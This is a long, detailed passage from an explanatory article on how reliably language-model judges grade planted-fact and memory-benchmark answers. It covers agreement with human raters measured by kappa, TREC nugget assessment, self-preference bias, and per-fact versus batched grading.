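| Claude 3 Haiku | +9.2 | +10.8 | +7.1 |
| GPT-4o | +9.7 | +10.2 | +10.6 |
| **Average of all nine** | +6.2 | +6.7 | +4.9 |

Laban and colleagues conclude that no judge systematically favoured its own model family, and the table supports this. GPT-4o overrated its own summaries by almost ten points, but the other two judges overrated them slightly more. Claude 3 Opus scored its own summaries lower than GPT-4o did.

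With GPT-4o as the judge, the overestimate ranges from 0.9 to 9.7 points across models, which is enough to change a ranking. When the models read the whole haystack, Claude 3 Opus scored 76.2 for coverage and Claude 3 Sonnet scored 73.6. Subtracting each model's overestimate gives 70.3 and 70.9, which reverses their order. This is only an illustration, because the 200 summaries were spread over nine models, so the estimate for each model is rough.

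The number of words per bullet point had almost no correlation with the judge's overestimate (between −0.08 and 0.02, depending on the judge). However, the prompt fixed the number of bullet points, and the models averaged only 25 to 38 words in each, so the result may not hold for answers that vary more in length.

### One fact per call or the whole list

Laban and colleagues sent the judge one fact at a time. A tester could instead send the answer once with a list of facts and ask for a list of labels, which takes much less input. Suppose an answer has 400 words, or roughly 530 tokens, and the tester is looking for 14 facts of seven tokens each. Not counting the instructions, separate calls need about 7,500 tokens of input, while a single call needs about 630.

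Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, note that checking each criterion separately multiplies the number of requests but raises the cost far less. This is because model providers can store the repeated part of a prompt and charge less for it.

Separate calls keep the verdicts independent. When one call judges a whole list, an early verdict or a good overall impression can influence later verdicts. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared the two methods in eight settings, and judging all the criteria together lowered accuracy in seven. A small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, also became more permissive, by an amount that depended on the criterion's position in the list. A larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

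Grading items in batches can change individual verdicts without changing average accuracy. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave small open models batches of 25 unrelated items to grade, then shuffled the items into different batches. On two of the three tasks, 11% to 22% of the verdicts changed, but overall agreement with human labels barely did. Both the neighbouring texts and the model's own earlier verdicts contributed to the changes. Facts checked against a single answer are more closely related than those items, so the size of the effect could differ in a recall test.

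If the judge returns only labels, in the order of the facts, they can also become misaligned. When the judge skips one fact and labels another twice, the program matches every label in between to the wrong fact. Counting the labels doesn't reveal the error, because the total is still correct. Asking the judge to write the fact's number beside each label would solve this.

Judging one fact per call is worth the extra calls when the judge is a small model or the facts are hard to decide. If the judge is strong and the facts are short and clear, giving it a list of facts in one call is probably good enough. A tester can check this by grading a sample of answers both ways.

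### Nuggets

Researchers who study search engines have graded answers this way since 2003, with people as the judges. They use the term "nugget" for a short fact that a good answer should contain. The method comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). TREC's track on retrieval-augmented generation tests systems that search a document collection and write an answer from what they find.

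People or language models draw up the nuggets from relevant documents and mark each as "vital" or "okay". Because the nuggets aren't planted, the list may omit something a good answer should contain, whereas a list of planted facts is complete by design. In both cases, the judge then reads an answer and decides whether each fact is in it, a step called assignment.

Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, compared how GPT-4o and NIST's assessors assigned nuggets to answers on the 2024 track. GPT-4o received up to ten nuggets per call and labelled each as supported, partly supported or not supported. GPT-4o and the assessors labelled the same answers for the same nuggets, covering 36 questions, 45 systems and about 14 nuggets per question, for a total of about 23,000 pairs of labels.

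The assessors used the partial label for 6.6% of nuggets and GPT-4o for 18.7%. Whether GPT-4o was stricter or more lenient than the assessors therefore depends on how partial support counts:

| Credit for partial support | Share found by assessors | Share found by GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | 27.2% | −8.4 |
| Half | 38.9% | 36.6% | −2.3 |
| Full | 42.2% | 45.9% | +3.7 |

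TREC's main score gives no credit for partial support, so GPT-4o was the stricter grader. Giving partial support half credit brings the totals closest, but mainly because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

A tester can avoid much of this problem by writing facts that can't be partly present. The fact about Calm contains an app, a length of time and a time of day, so it could be split into three facts. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed criteria that combined several independent conditions, then tested judges on the rest.

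### Agreement on a fact and agreement on a system

The published percentages also show how often GPT-4o judged a single nugget correctly, if the assessors' labels are taken as correct. GPT-4o and the assessors both called 23.8% of the nuggets fully supported. GPT-4o missed another 11.8% that the assessors called fully supported, and accepted 3.4% that they did not. Its sensitivity was therefore 67%, its specificity 95% and its overall agreement with the assessors 85%.

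Agreement on the ranking of systems was much better. Pradeep and colleagues measured it with Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When language models both wrote and assigned the nuggets, tau was 0.887 on TREC's main score, so about 94% of pairs were in the same order as in the human evaluation.

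For the same comparison on one question at a time, tau averaged only 0.490. It rose to 0.662 when people edited the nuggets and only the assignment was automated. Pradeep and colleagues consider the fully automatic method adequate for comparing systems but not for finding out what went wrong in an individual answer.

Newer judges do better on single facts, at least when the criteria are clear. Peng and colleagues tested 18 models on research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, and each verdict covered one criterion. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, about the same as the human annotators' 94.5%. On records of coding agents at work, which averaged 49,400 tokens, the best score was 89.4%.

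Agreement was lower on students' chemistry answers. Rao and Callison-Burch had three cheaper 2026 models check these answers for specific points, and the models matched the teaching assistants' labels in only 76% to 79% of cases. Some of the gap may come from differences in labeling, since Peng and colleagues had two groups label every item and then resolved the disagreements.

### The latest TREC results

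The 2025 track used longer questions, several sentences each, and GPT-4.1 as the judge. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, publish scores for 20 systems on 22 questions, with assignment by NIST's assessors and by GPT-4.1 on the same human-edited nuggets. The score is the share of vital nuggets with full support. These are five of the systems:

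| System | Assessors | GPT-4.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 39% | 48% | +9 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 37% | 50% | +13 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-selector | 30% | 46% | +16 |
| uema2lab_base | 27% | 31% | +4 |
| genSubQ_merge | 22% | 25% | +3 |
| **Average of all 20** | 24.8% | 34.1% | +9.3 |

GPT-4.1 gave all 20 systems higher scores than the assessors did. A year earlier, GPT-4o had been stricter than the assessors under the same rule for partial support. The judge, the questions and the systems had all changed, so we can't tell which change was responsible. But a tester can't assume that a judge's errors will keep going in the same direction.

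The two methods rank the systems fairly similarly. Of the 190 pairs of systems, 171 are in the same order under both methods, 14 are reversed and five are tied under one of them. The assessors rank Kun-Third first of the 20 systems, and GPT-4.1 ranks it second. Eleven of the 14 reversals involve LAS-agentic-RAG-selector, uema2lab_base or genSubQ_merge, the systems whose differences were furthest from the average. Some of that variation is probably due to chance, since each score is based on only 22 questions.

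Upadhyay and colleagues also report the share of subtopics that each answer covers, and automatic assignment changed the ranking of systems on this score too. An answer covers a subtopic if it fully supports at least one of the subtopic's nuggets, so a single false positive can make a missed subtopic count as covered.

### Three experts and 64 facts

A smaller check shows that a comparison of two systems can be convincing even if it reveals little about individual verdicts. *PULSAR* (Constable, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system for investment documents and compares it with the one it replaced. On 75 questions, at the setting used in practice, a judge found 73% of the expected facts in PULSAR's answers and 27% in the old system's.

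Three experts then read both systems' answers to 15 of the questions, without knowing which system wrote each answer. They marked whether each of 64 facts was present in each system's answer, giving 128 verdicts per expert. The experts agreed closely with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of 0.89. Fact recall scores based on each expert's verdicts correlated with the judge's scores at 0.94 to 0.98. PULSAR led on these questions by 32 points according to the judge and by 32 to 41 points according to the experts.

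The judge was clearly right about which system was better. But Constable and colleagues don't report how often it agreed with the experts on individual facts, and the correlations don't measure this. If the judge misses one fact in an answer and wrongly accepts another, the answer's recall is still correct. A high correlation is also easier to reach when one system returns far more of the facts than the other.

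### Which errors average out

A judge's random errors matter less as the number of facts grows. Suppose a judge gets 10% of its verdicts wrong at random, and two systems return 40% and 50% of the facts. Their expected scores are 42% and 50%, because the judge misses some present facts and accepts some absent ones. With ten facts, the judge's errors give each score a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points, which is more than the 8-point gap between the expected scores. With 1,000 facts, the standard deviation is less than one point, and the judge will almost always rank the two systems correctly, even though each verdict is still 10% likely to be wrong.

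Adding more facts makes the score more accurate only if the judge's errors are independent. If the judge consistently accepts vague mentions that people would reject, the score will stay too high however many facts are added. GPT-4.1's extra nine points on the TREC systems are an error of this kind. A high rank correlation doesn't show that the scores are right, because an error that raises every system's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. If the error depends on how a system writes, it can change the ranking too.

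Asking the same judge several times reduces only the random part of its error. Adding judges from other companies helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at cases where Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and no text, was most confident and wrong. Judges built on models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. In most of those cases, a majority vote would have confirmed the error.

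## How closely do judges agree with human raters?

In published checks on tests of planted facts and conversational memory, the judge and the human raters usually give the same yes-or-no verdict on 92% to 99% of answers. These percentages are hard to compare because they rise when the answers are easy to judge or when the judge has been tuned on the same answers used for the check. They also mean little without a figure for how often people agree with one another.

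### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of answers on which the judge and the human rater give the same verdict. A useless judge can score well on it. For example, if 95 of 100 answers contain the planted fact, a judge that marks every answer as containing it, regardless of the answer's content, will agree with a careful human rater 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

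κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the human rater each assigned verdicts at random while keeping their own proportions of yes and no. For two labels, it is the product of the two yes rates plus the product of the two no rates. Here the judge labels 100% of the answers yes and the human rater labels 95% yes, so P_e = 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95. Observed agreement is also 0.95, so kappa is 0.

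The table compares this judge with one that makes two mistakes, one in each direction:

| Judge | Answers with the fact | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes to everything | 95 of 100 | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Rejects one good answer, accepts one bad one | 95 of 100 | 98% | 90.5% | 0.79 |
| Rejects one good answer, accepts one bad one | 50 of 100 | 98% | 50% | 0.96 |

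The last two rows have the same number of mistakes but very different kappas. In the first of them, the judge has only five bad answers to catch and misses one, so that single error has a large effect on kappa. Needle tests of strong models often look like this because the models rarely answer wrongly. If testers publish the counts of true and false positives and negatives, readers can calculate kappa, sensitivity and specificity.

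Correlation is a poor substitute for either measure because, as with *Summary of a Haystack*, it can be high even when a judge is consistently too harsh or too generous. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that scores every answer about 0.3 points too low on a 0-to-1 scale. The correlation is 0.95, but kappa is only 0.45.

### Chroma's tuned judge

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) describes a check on needle answers. Chroma, which works on retrieval for AI applications, tested 18 models with needles such as a college classmate's advice to write every week. Some haystacks also contained distractors, such as a professor's advice to write every day. GPT-4.1 judged the answers in these tests and on LongMemEval.

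Chroma labelled about 500 needle answers and 600 LongMemEval answers by hand as correct or incorrect, and GPT-4.1 then labelled the same answers. Chroma repeatedly reviewed the disagreements, revised the grading prompt and reran the judge until agreement passed 99%, which means at most four disagreements in 500 answers.

Revising a grading prompt until the judge agrees with human raters on a set of answers is sensible, but the final percentage overstates how well the judge will do on new answers. If the judge rejects "weekly" because the planted fact was worded as "every week", a new sentence in the prompt can fix that mistake without helping with the next unfamiliar paraphrase. The percentage can also be high by chance. A prompt that agrees with people on 98% of answers in general has about a 3% chance of exceeding 99% on a particular set of 500, and trying several prompts until one succeeds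 makes such a lucky score more likely.

The usual remedy is to hold back some of the labelled answers, tune the prompt on the rest, and report agreement on the answers held back. Chroma doesn't describe a held-out set or report the number of raters or a kappa. Its needle experiments made 194,480 calls to the tested models, and only about 0.25% of the needle answers were labelled. The 99% figure doesn't measure agreement on the unlabelled answers, though that agreement was probably still high because many needle answers are easy to grade.

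Other studies have used separate labels to measure agreement. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* collected human labels for 150 LoCoMo answers and used them only for this purpose. The three raters didn't know which system had written each answer. In *EvalMem* (2026), a framework for diagnosing memory failures, three trained annotators practised on 30 examples, and the reported agreement excludes those examples.

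### What 25 questions can show

A small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty even if nobody has tuned the judge on it. In one check of GPT-4o-mini as a judge, five people also judged a memory system's answers to 25 questions each from LoCoMo and LongMemEval. Their agreement with the judge was 98.4% on LoCoMo, with a kappa of 0.89, and 99.2% on LongMemEval, with a kappa of 0.98. The 95% interval for the LoCoMo kappa ran from 0.74 to 1.00, which is consistent with anything from noticeable mistakes to perfect agreement.

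Even that interval is probably too narrow. With 25 verdicts, one disagreement would give 96%, so 98.4% must come from counting all five people's ratings separately, as 123 matches out of 125. A common approximation for the interval is

κ ± 1.96 × √(P_o(1 − P_o) / n) / (1 − P_e)

and it reproduces the published lower limit if n is 125. But five ratings of the same answer are not as informative as ratings of five different answers. If the extra ratings added nothing, n would be 25 and the lower limit would fall to about 0.56. The truth is somewhere in between.

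The published figures also imply that the judge accepted 23 of the 25 LoCoMo answers, so the evidence that it can reject a wrong answer comes from two examples. On 1,994 answers, Han and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.71 between GPT-4o-mini and people. They used different questions and a scale with partial credit, so the two results don't contradict each other, but 0.71 is below the lower end of the LoCoMo interval.

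### Three labels or two

The number of labels matters because people and judges disagree most about partial answers. In *A-TMA*, a paper on how memory systems handle changing facts, Shi, Tang and Tung (2026) checked 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B had graded. Half came from LoCoMo and half from their own benchmark, which asks about a user's current and earlier circumstances. A human annotator labelled each answer correct, partially correct or incorrect without seeing the judge's label or the name of the system.

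| Answers | Labels | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | Three | 80% | 0.70 |
| All 100 | Two | 93% | 0.85 |
| 50 on changing facts | Three | 88% | 0.82 |
| 50 from LoCoMo | Three | 72% | 0.58 |

Shi and colleagues got the two-label result by combining "correct" and "partially correct" into "acceptable". The annotator and the judge disagreed on 20 answers when using three labels and on seven when using two, so 13 of the disagreements were about whether an answer was fully or partly correct. Many involved relative dates, or answers that named the main entity but left out a necessary qualifier.

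A recall score usually needs to group partial answers with wrong ones instead. If the planted fact is that someone meditates for 15 minutes each morning, an answer that mentions only the meditation doesn't contain the fact. This grouping would bring back all 13 disagreements, and agreement would be between 80% and 87%. The kappa of 0.85 is good evidence that the judge can separate wrong answers from answers that are at least partly right, which is easier than deciding whether the whole fact is present.

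### LazyMem's audit of every verdict

*LazyMem* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checked far more answers than the other studies. It compared 13 ways of supplying a model with memories, testing all 13 on 100 LongMemEval questions and 12 of them on 314 LoCoMo questions. Three experts then reviewed all 5,068 of the judge's verdicts and settled each by majority vote. They could read the full conversation, which the judge had not seen.

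| | LongMemEval | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 1,300 | 3,768 |
| False negatives | 18 | 293 |
| False positives | 16 | 1 |
| Agreement | 97.4% | 92.2% |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 88% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99.9% |
| Kappa | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The last three rows are calculated from the published scores and error counts. On LongMemEval, the judge's mistakes in the two directions nearly cancel out. On LoCoMo, almost all of its mistakes are in the same direction, and nearly one in five of its rejections was wrong.

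Such strictness is surprising on LoCoMo, where many testers use the generous prompt associated with Mem0. But Yu and colleagues don't report using that prompt. They say they used the two benchmarks' official evaluation scripts and judge prompts, and changed only the judge, to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They don't print the wording of the LoCoMo judge prompt.

The errors also don't look like those of a judge following the generous prompt, which explicitly allows longer answers and other ways of writing a date. The judge rejected "3 weddings" when the reference was "3", and failed to match "last week" to the right date. It also produced only one false positive. In the penfieldlabs audit, GPT-4o-mini accepted about 11% of answers with a specific error. At that rate, there would have been about 70 false positives here even if only half of the roughly 1,280 bad LoCoMo answers had contained such an error.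 The prompt, the judge or both must have been stricter, but the audit can't separate these explanations.

The type of wrong answer may also have made judging easier. The answering prompt instructed models to say what was missing instead of inventing facts, and a reply that the memories don't contain the date is easier to reject than a vague answer on the right topic.

Faulty reference answers may have caused some of the false negatives. The experts found 19 LoCoMo questions with faulty references and kept them in the audit. When a judge followed a faulty reference and rejected a true answer, the experts could count this as the judge's mistake. Those questions account for 228 of the 3,768 verdicts. Even if all 228 were false negatives, 65 others would remain, so faulty references can't explain every false negative.

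The experts also saw the judge's verdict before giving their own, unlike the annotator in *A-TMA*. People who review a decision tend to accept it in borderline cases, which would slightly inflate the measured agreement.

### Where the disagreements occur

Two smaller checks suggest that judges are not generally too strict on LoCoMo. *REMem* (2026), a paper on memory for past events, compared a judge with human verdicts on 100 randomly chosen LoCoMo answers and found seven disagreements. The judge was too lenient in five, accepting incomplete lists and mistakes about time, and too strict in two, where it missed a valid paraphrase. It accepted 74 answers and the humans accepted 71, which gives a kappa of 0.82.

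*EvalMem* compared the judge with human annotators on 120 answers from LoCoMo, LongMemEval and a third memory benchmark, and they disagreed on only four. The disagreements involved long answers that contained both the right value and outdated details, hedged guesses on questions with no answer, and dates written differently from the reference.

| Check | Benchmark | Verdicts | Agreement | Kappa |
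|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma, after tuning | Needles | about 500 | over 99% | not reported |
| Chroma, after tuning | LongMemEval | about 600 | over 99% | not reported |
| *EvalMem* | Three memory benchmarks | 120 | 96.7% | 0.91 |
| Yu and colleagues | LongMemEval | 1,300 | 97.4% | 0.93 |
| Yu and colleagues | LoCoMo | 3,768 | 92.2% | 0.84 |
| *REMem* | LoCoMo | 100 | 93% | 0.82 |
| Shi and colleagues, two labels | LoCoMo and changing facts | 100 | 93% | 0.85 |

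The judge in *AMA-Bench* agreed with human raters on 92.67% of 300 answers, which is in the same range. LoCoMo seems harder to grade than LongMemEval, perhaps because its reference answers are short, sometimes wrong, and often concern dates that speakers mention only indirectly. The direction of the judges' errors is much less consistent than their agreement rates.

### How closely people agree with one another

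A judge can't be expected to agree perfectly with people who disagree among themselves. Researchers therefore compare judge–human agreement with human–human agreement, often called the human ceiling. Han and colleagues measured both on the same 1,994 answers from question-answering systems. Three trained experts gave each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference, and their average kappa with one another was 0.80. The 54 judges did the same task. These are the average kappas between some of them and the experts:

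| Judge | Kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 |

GPT-4.1, the judge in Chroma's tests, agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. The best judges here are old models by late 2026, so this level of agreement no longer requires a frontier model.

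The ceiling of 0.80 doesn't apply to every test, because Han and colleagues' scale includes partial credit, which makes agreement harder. People agree more when they give simpler verdicts on memory questions. Two annotators judged all 500 LongMemEval responses for *Where to Look and What to Use* and reached a kappa of 0.92. In *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), which tests long-term memory in personalised assistants, pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.86 to 0.90. A judge's kappa of 0.84 on LoCoMo is above 0.80, but that alone doesn't show that the judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other.

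Human–human agreement isn't strictly an upper limit on judge–human agreement either. Suppose each person gets 5% of verdicts wrong, independently of the others. Two people then agree on 90.5% of answers, but a perfect judge agrees with each of them on 95%. This may have happened to some extent in *ProMemAgent* (2026), which evaluates assistants that offer help without being asked. GPT-5-mini agreed with two annotators 95.3% of the time on average, while the annotators agreed with each other 93.9% of the time.

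Han and colleagues are cautious about the four judges that agreed unusually closely with the experts. We can't tell from agreement figures whether such a judge is more reliable than a single person or is ignoring subtleties that people reasonably disagree about.

### What a pooled label hides

Most audits combine several people's verdicts into one label before comparing it with the judge's. This makes the judge look better than the people, even if it is no better than any of them. In the same example, the majority verdict of three people is wrong only 0.7% of the time, because at least two of them must make the same mistake. A judge that is wrong 5% of the time, as each person is, would agree with that majority on 94.3% of answers, while two individuals would agree with each other on only 90.5%.

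*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in real ratings from software engineering. In one dataset, six people rated how well 400 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to code changes, explained the reason for the change. The paper measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works with ordered grades and several raters. To get a fair comparison, it compared each person's ratings with the median of the other five.

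| Messages | Between people | GPT-4 with the pooled label | One person with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| The 200 with most disagreement | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

GPT-4 scores higher than people in both rows under the usual comparison. It scores slightly lower than the held-out person overall, and its remaining lead on the disputed messages is small enough to be due to chance.

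Testing a judge only on disputed items also makes it look better than it is. On disputed summaries of computer code, GPT-4 Turbo seemed far better than people even after the correction. He and colleagues then put a human rater in the judge's place and selected the summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. That rater seemed better than the other two by a similar margin. Selecting items because two raters disagree on them will always make those raters look unreliable compared with someone whose ratings weren't used in the selection.

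Judging whether a planted fact is present depends less on taste than judging whether a commit message is clear, so pooling raters' verdicts should do less harm in a needle test. But a majority vote still hides disagreement, because an answer that all three experts accepted gets the same label as one that only two accepted. The *LazyMem* audit reports the majority decisions but not how often the experts split, so one expert may have agreed with the judge on some of its 293 false negatives on LoCoMo. Publishing each rater's verdict, as He and colleagues recommend, would show whether this happened.

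### From easy needles to hard ones

A high agreement figure depends as much on the mix of answers in the sample as on the judge. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 99.5% of clear answers, such as exact copies of the planted fact and plain refusals, and on 60% of borderline ones. Overall agreement is 97.5% if 5% of the answers are borderline, but falls to 84% for the same judge if 40% are. Kappa doesn't correct for this because it adjusts for the balance of yes and no verdicts, not for difficulty.

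*From Recall to Forgetting* looked at easy and hard cases separately, using 100 grading decisions chosen by how three language-model judges had voted. These included 25 unanimous acceptances and 25 two-to-one splits. Human annotators agreed with the judges' majority more often when the judges were unanimous than when they were split. Running two or three judges and comparing their votes is therefore a cheap way to find answers that people should read, though it will miss errors that all the judges share.

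Near-perfect agreement with human raters on a classic needle shows that the grading works for that needle. The judge recognises the fact in the tested model's usual wording, doesn't count refusals as correct answers, and returns verdicts that the program can read. This is most of what a tester needs to know if the test plants the same sentence thousands of times.

Agreement with human raters on a simple needle is much weaker evidence of how well a judge will grade a needle with a date, several parts or an older version elsewhere in the haystack. Those features caused trouble in the audits of memory tests, and a simple needle may have none of them. With Chroma's needle, a judge could grade "write every week" correctly every time and still be unreliable on "write regularly", or on an answer that gives both the classmate's advice and the professor's without saying whose is whose.

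A tester who moves to harder needles should therefore label a new sample with fairly many answers of each type. If a judge makes no mistakes on n answers of one type, its true error rate on that type could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 10% for 30 answers and 1% for 300.

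## Does a judge favour some models, some answer styles or its own beliefs?

A judge is biased if its error rate depends on something other than whether the planted fact is in the answer, such as which model wrote the answer, how the answer is written, or whether the fact agrees with what the judge learned in training. In tests with a reference, researchers have found little sign that judges favour their own model family. Answer style has clearer effects. Some older judges also rejected most answers that matched a reference containing a false statement.

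Bias threatens comparisons between models more than uniform error does. Suppose model A returns the fact in 70 of 100 answers and model B in 65. If the judge wrongly accepts 10% of each model's misses, the scores are 73 and 68.5, so A still leads. If it makes about the same number of mistakes but accepts none of A's misses and 20% of B's, the scores are 70 and 72, so B wrongly leads.

### Why a judge might prefer its own writing

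A language model estimates how likely each next token is, and it assigns higher probability to text that resembles its own writing. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) argues that judges tend to give such text higher scores, in effect treating likely text as good text. If so, a judge can favour its own answers without recognising who wrote them. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) also cites research that links self-preference to the text's familiarity as well as the model family.

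If familiarity causes the bias, a judge from a different family may not remove it completely. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends reserving one family for judging and never testing models from it, but warns that the bias could persist because different models share much of their training data.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge's own answer may really be better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) raises this objection to earlier research. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) avoided this problem by using tasks with known right answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of that preference was justified. Judges favoured their own wrong answers mainly on tasks they were bad at, and did so less when they wrote out long reasoning before the verdict.

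*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge that can't answer a question is probably also bad at grading other models' answers to it, so it may vote for its own wrong answer out of incompetence rather than favouritism. The paper compares how judges voted on their own answers with how they voted on another model's. Only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, but those examples accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured. Self-preference seems to be real but concentrated in fewer cases than earlier research suggested.

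### Open-ended quality and checklists

Self-preference is common when judges grade open-ended quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a panel of models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the rest of the panel did. Raw scores did not always show this preference. One judge, Terra, scored its own answer 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a scale of 0 to 5, but still ranked it above 93.7% of the competing answers. The paper relies mainly on ranks because raw scores partly reflect how strict a judge is with all answers.

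Judges seem to show less self-preference when the criteria are easier to verify. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) studied HealthBench, a medical benchmark that grades answers against lists of criteria. Self-preference could change scores significantly, but it was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which depend less on opinion. Judges from Meta's Llama family showed no strong preference for their own family. Grading a needle test should depend even less on opinion, since many correct answers repeat nearly the same sentence whichever model writes them.

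### MCiteBench's judge swap

Swapping the judge is a common way to look for self-preference in reference-based grading. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MCITEBENCH*, tested how well models answer questions about research papers and cite their sources. GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the tested models. To check whether it favoured itself, they had DeepSeek V3 grade answers to 90 randomly chosen questions. These are the published scores:

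| Tested model | GPT-4o as judge | DeepSeek V3 as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.72% | 76.11% | +9.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.55% | 72.22% | +7.67 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 63.77% | 65.00% | +1.23 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 62.53% | 67.78% | +5.25 |

The last two models changed places when DeepSeek V3 replaced GPT-4o as the judge, although Hu and colleagues conclude that the ranking stayed the same. They also conclude that self-preference had no significant effect. The OpenAI models had a larger lead with DeepSeek V3 as the judge than with GPT-4o, the opposite of what self-preference by GPT-4o would produce.

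However, the two columns don't cover the same answers. The judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2, so an average over 90 answers can only change in steps of 0.56 percentage points. All the DeepSeek scores fit those steps, but none of the GPT-4o scores do. The GPT-4o scores match each model's average over the full benchmark of 3,000 questions. The DeepSeek column covers only 90 answers, so differences of several points could easily be due to chance.

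Two-thirds of the questions also ask for explanations, which the judge grades partly on logic and clarity. The swap is therefore weak evidence about self-preference, and even weaker evidence about needle tests. A better version would give a second judge exactly the same answers. Machlab and Battle could run it, because their judge, GPT-4 Turbo, also graded its own answers.

### Comparing judges with people by model family

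Human raters offer a more direct check, because they can grade answers from both families without knowing which model was used. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) included this check in a study of how users' expectations affect their opinions of a model. The 162 participants used GPT or Claude models to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5, and three people per task scored a sample of 54 results blind.

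| Models used | GPT-5's average | Human average | Published difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3.85 | 3.52 | +0.33 |
| Claude | 3.56 | 3.40 | +0.15 |

GPT-5 gave higher scores than people did to both GPT and Claude results, and the gap was 0.18 points larger for GPT, its own family. That difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), but the sample may have been too small to detect a bias of this size reliably. GPT-5's scores also correlated less with human scores on GPT results (0.179) than on Claude results (0.483).

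Even a significant gap wouldn't prove favouritism, because a judge from another company might also have scored the GPT results higher than people did, as happened with GPT-4o's summaries in *Summary of a Haystack*. DeShong and colleagues address this by comparing each judge with a control judge. They had five judges score two small models that coach dental hygiene students, and no judge met their criterion for favouring its own family. But no expert had graded the answers, so they couldn't rule out a bias that all the judges shared.

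The tasks in Morabito and colleagues' study also depend much more on taste than a needle test does. Only the image task had a fixed target for comparison, and GPT-5 agreed with people much more on that task (a correlation of 0.575) than on the acronym task (0.156).

### MemLens: a slightly generous judge

The closest evidence to a planted-fact test comes from *MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 27 models that read both text and images, along with seven memory agents, on 789 questions about conversations of up to 256,000 tokens. As in a needle test, they placed the sessions containing the relevant facts among sessions that didn't help. The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, was also one of the tested models, as were several related models.

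GPT-5.4-mini regraded a sample of 800 of the 73,784 answers and agreed with the original judge on 96.4% of the sample, with a kappa of 0.93. The sample included 200 answers that had automatically received a zero and 15 empty ones, all of which should be easy to agree on. If the judges agreed on all 215, they agreed on about 95% of the other 585.

The Qwen judge accepted more answers than GPT-5.4-mini did, by 3.0 percentage points for Qwen models and 2.7 for the others. Ren and colleagues had decided in advance that a difference of 3 points between these two figures would matter in practice, and the difference was about 0.3. This is better evidence than the swap in *MCITEBENCH*, because both judges graded the same answers and the questions mostly had short, definite answers.

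Three people also labelled 484 answers and discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus. The judge agreed with 93.6% of their labels, with a kappa of 0.86. It made 29 false positives and only two false negatives. The false positives fell into these groups:

| Type of question | False positives | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact from one session | 11 | Short answer that only partly matched |
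| Refusing a question with no answer | 10 | Hedge counted as a refusal |
| Giving the latest version of a changing fact | 5 | Long answer that didn't literally match |
| Combining sessions or reasoning about time | 3 | Various borderline cases |

The two model judges differed most in judging recall of a fact from one session, the task most similar to a needle test. The Qwen judge accepted 45.6% of these answers and GPT-5.4-mini accepted 39.1%, a gap that a tester would miss by looking only at overall agreement.

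### Short and long answers

The judge in *MEMLENS* was also too lenient with answers of one to three words, probably because such short answers contain little that could conflict with the reference. An example is the answer "a necklace" when the reference is a shell necklace. The judge could therefore favour a model that usually answers in one or two words over one that writes full sentences.

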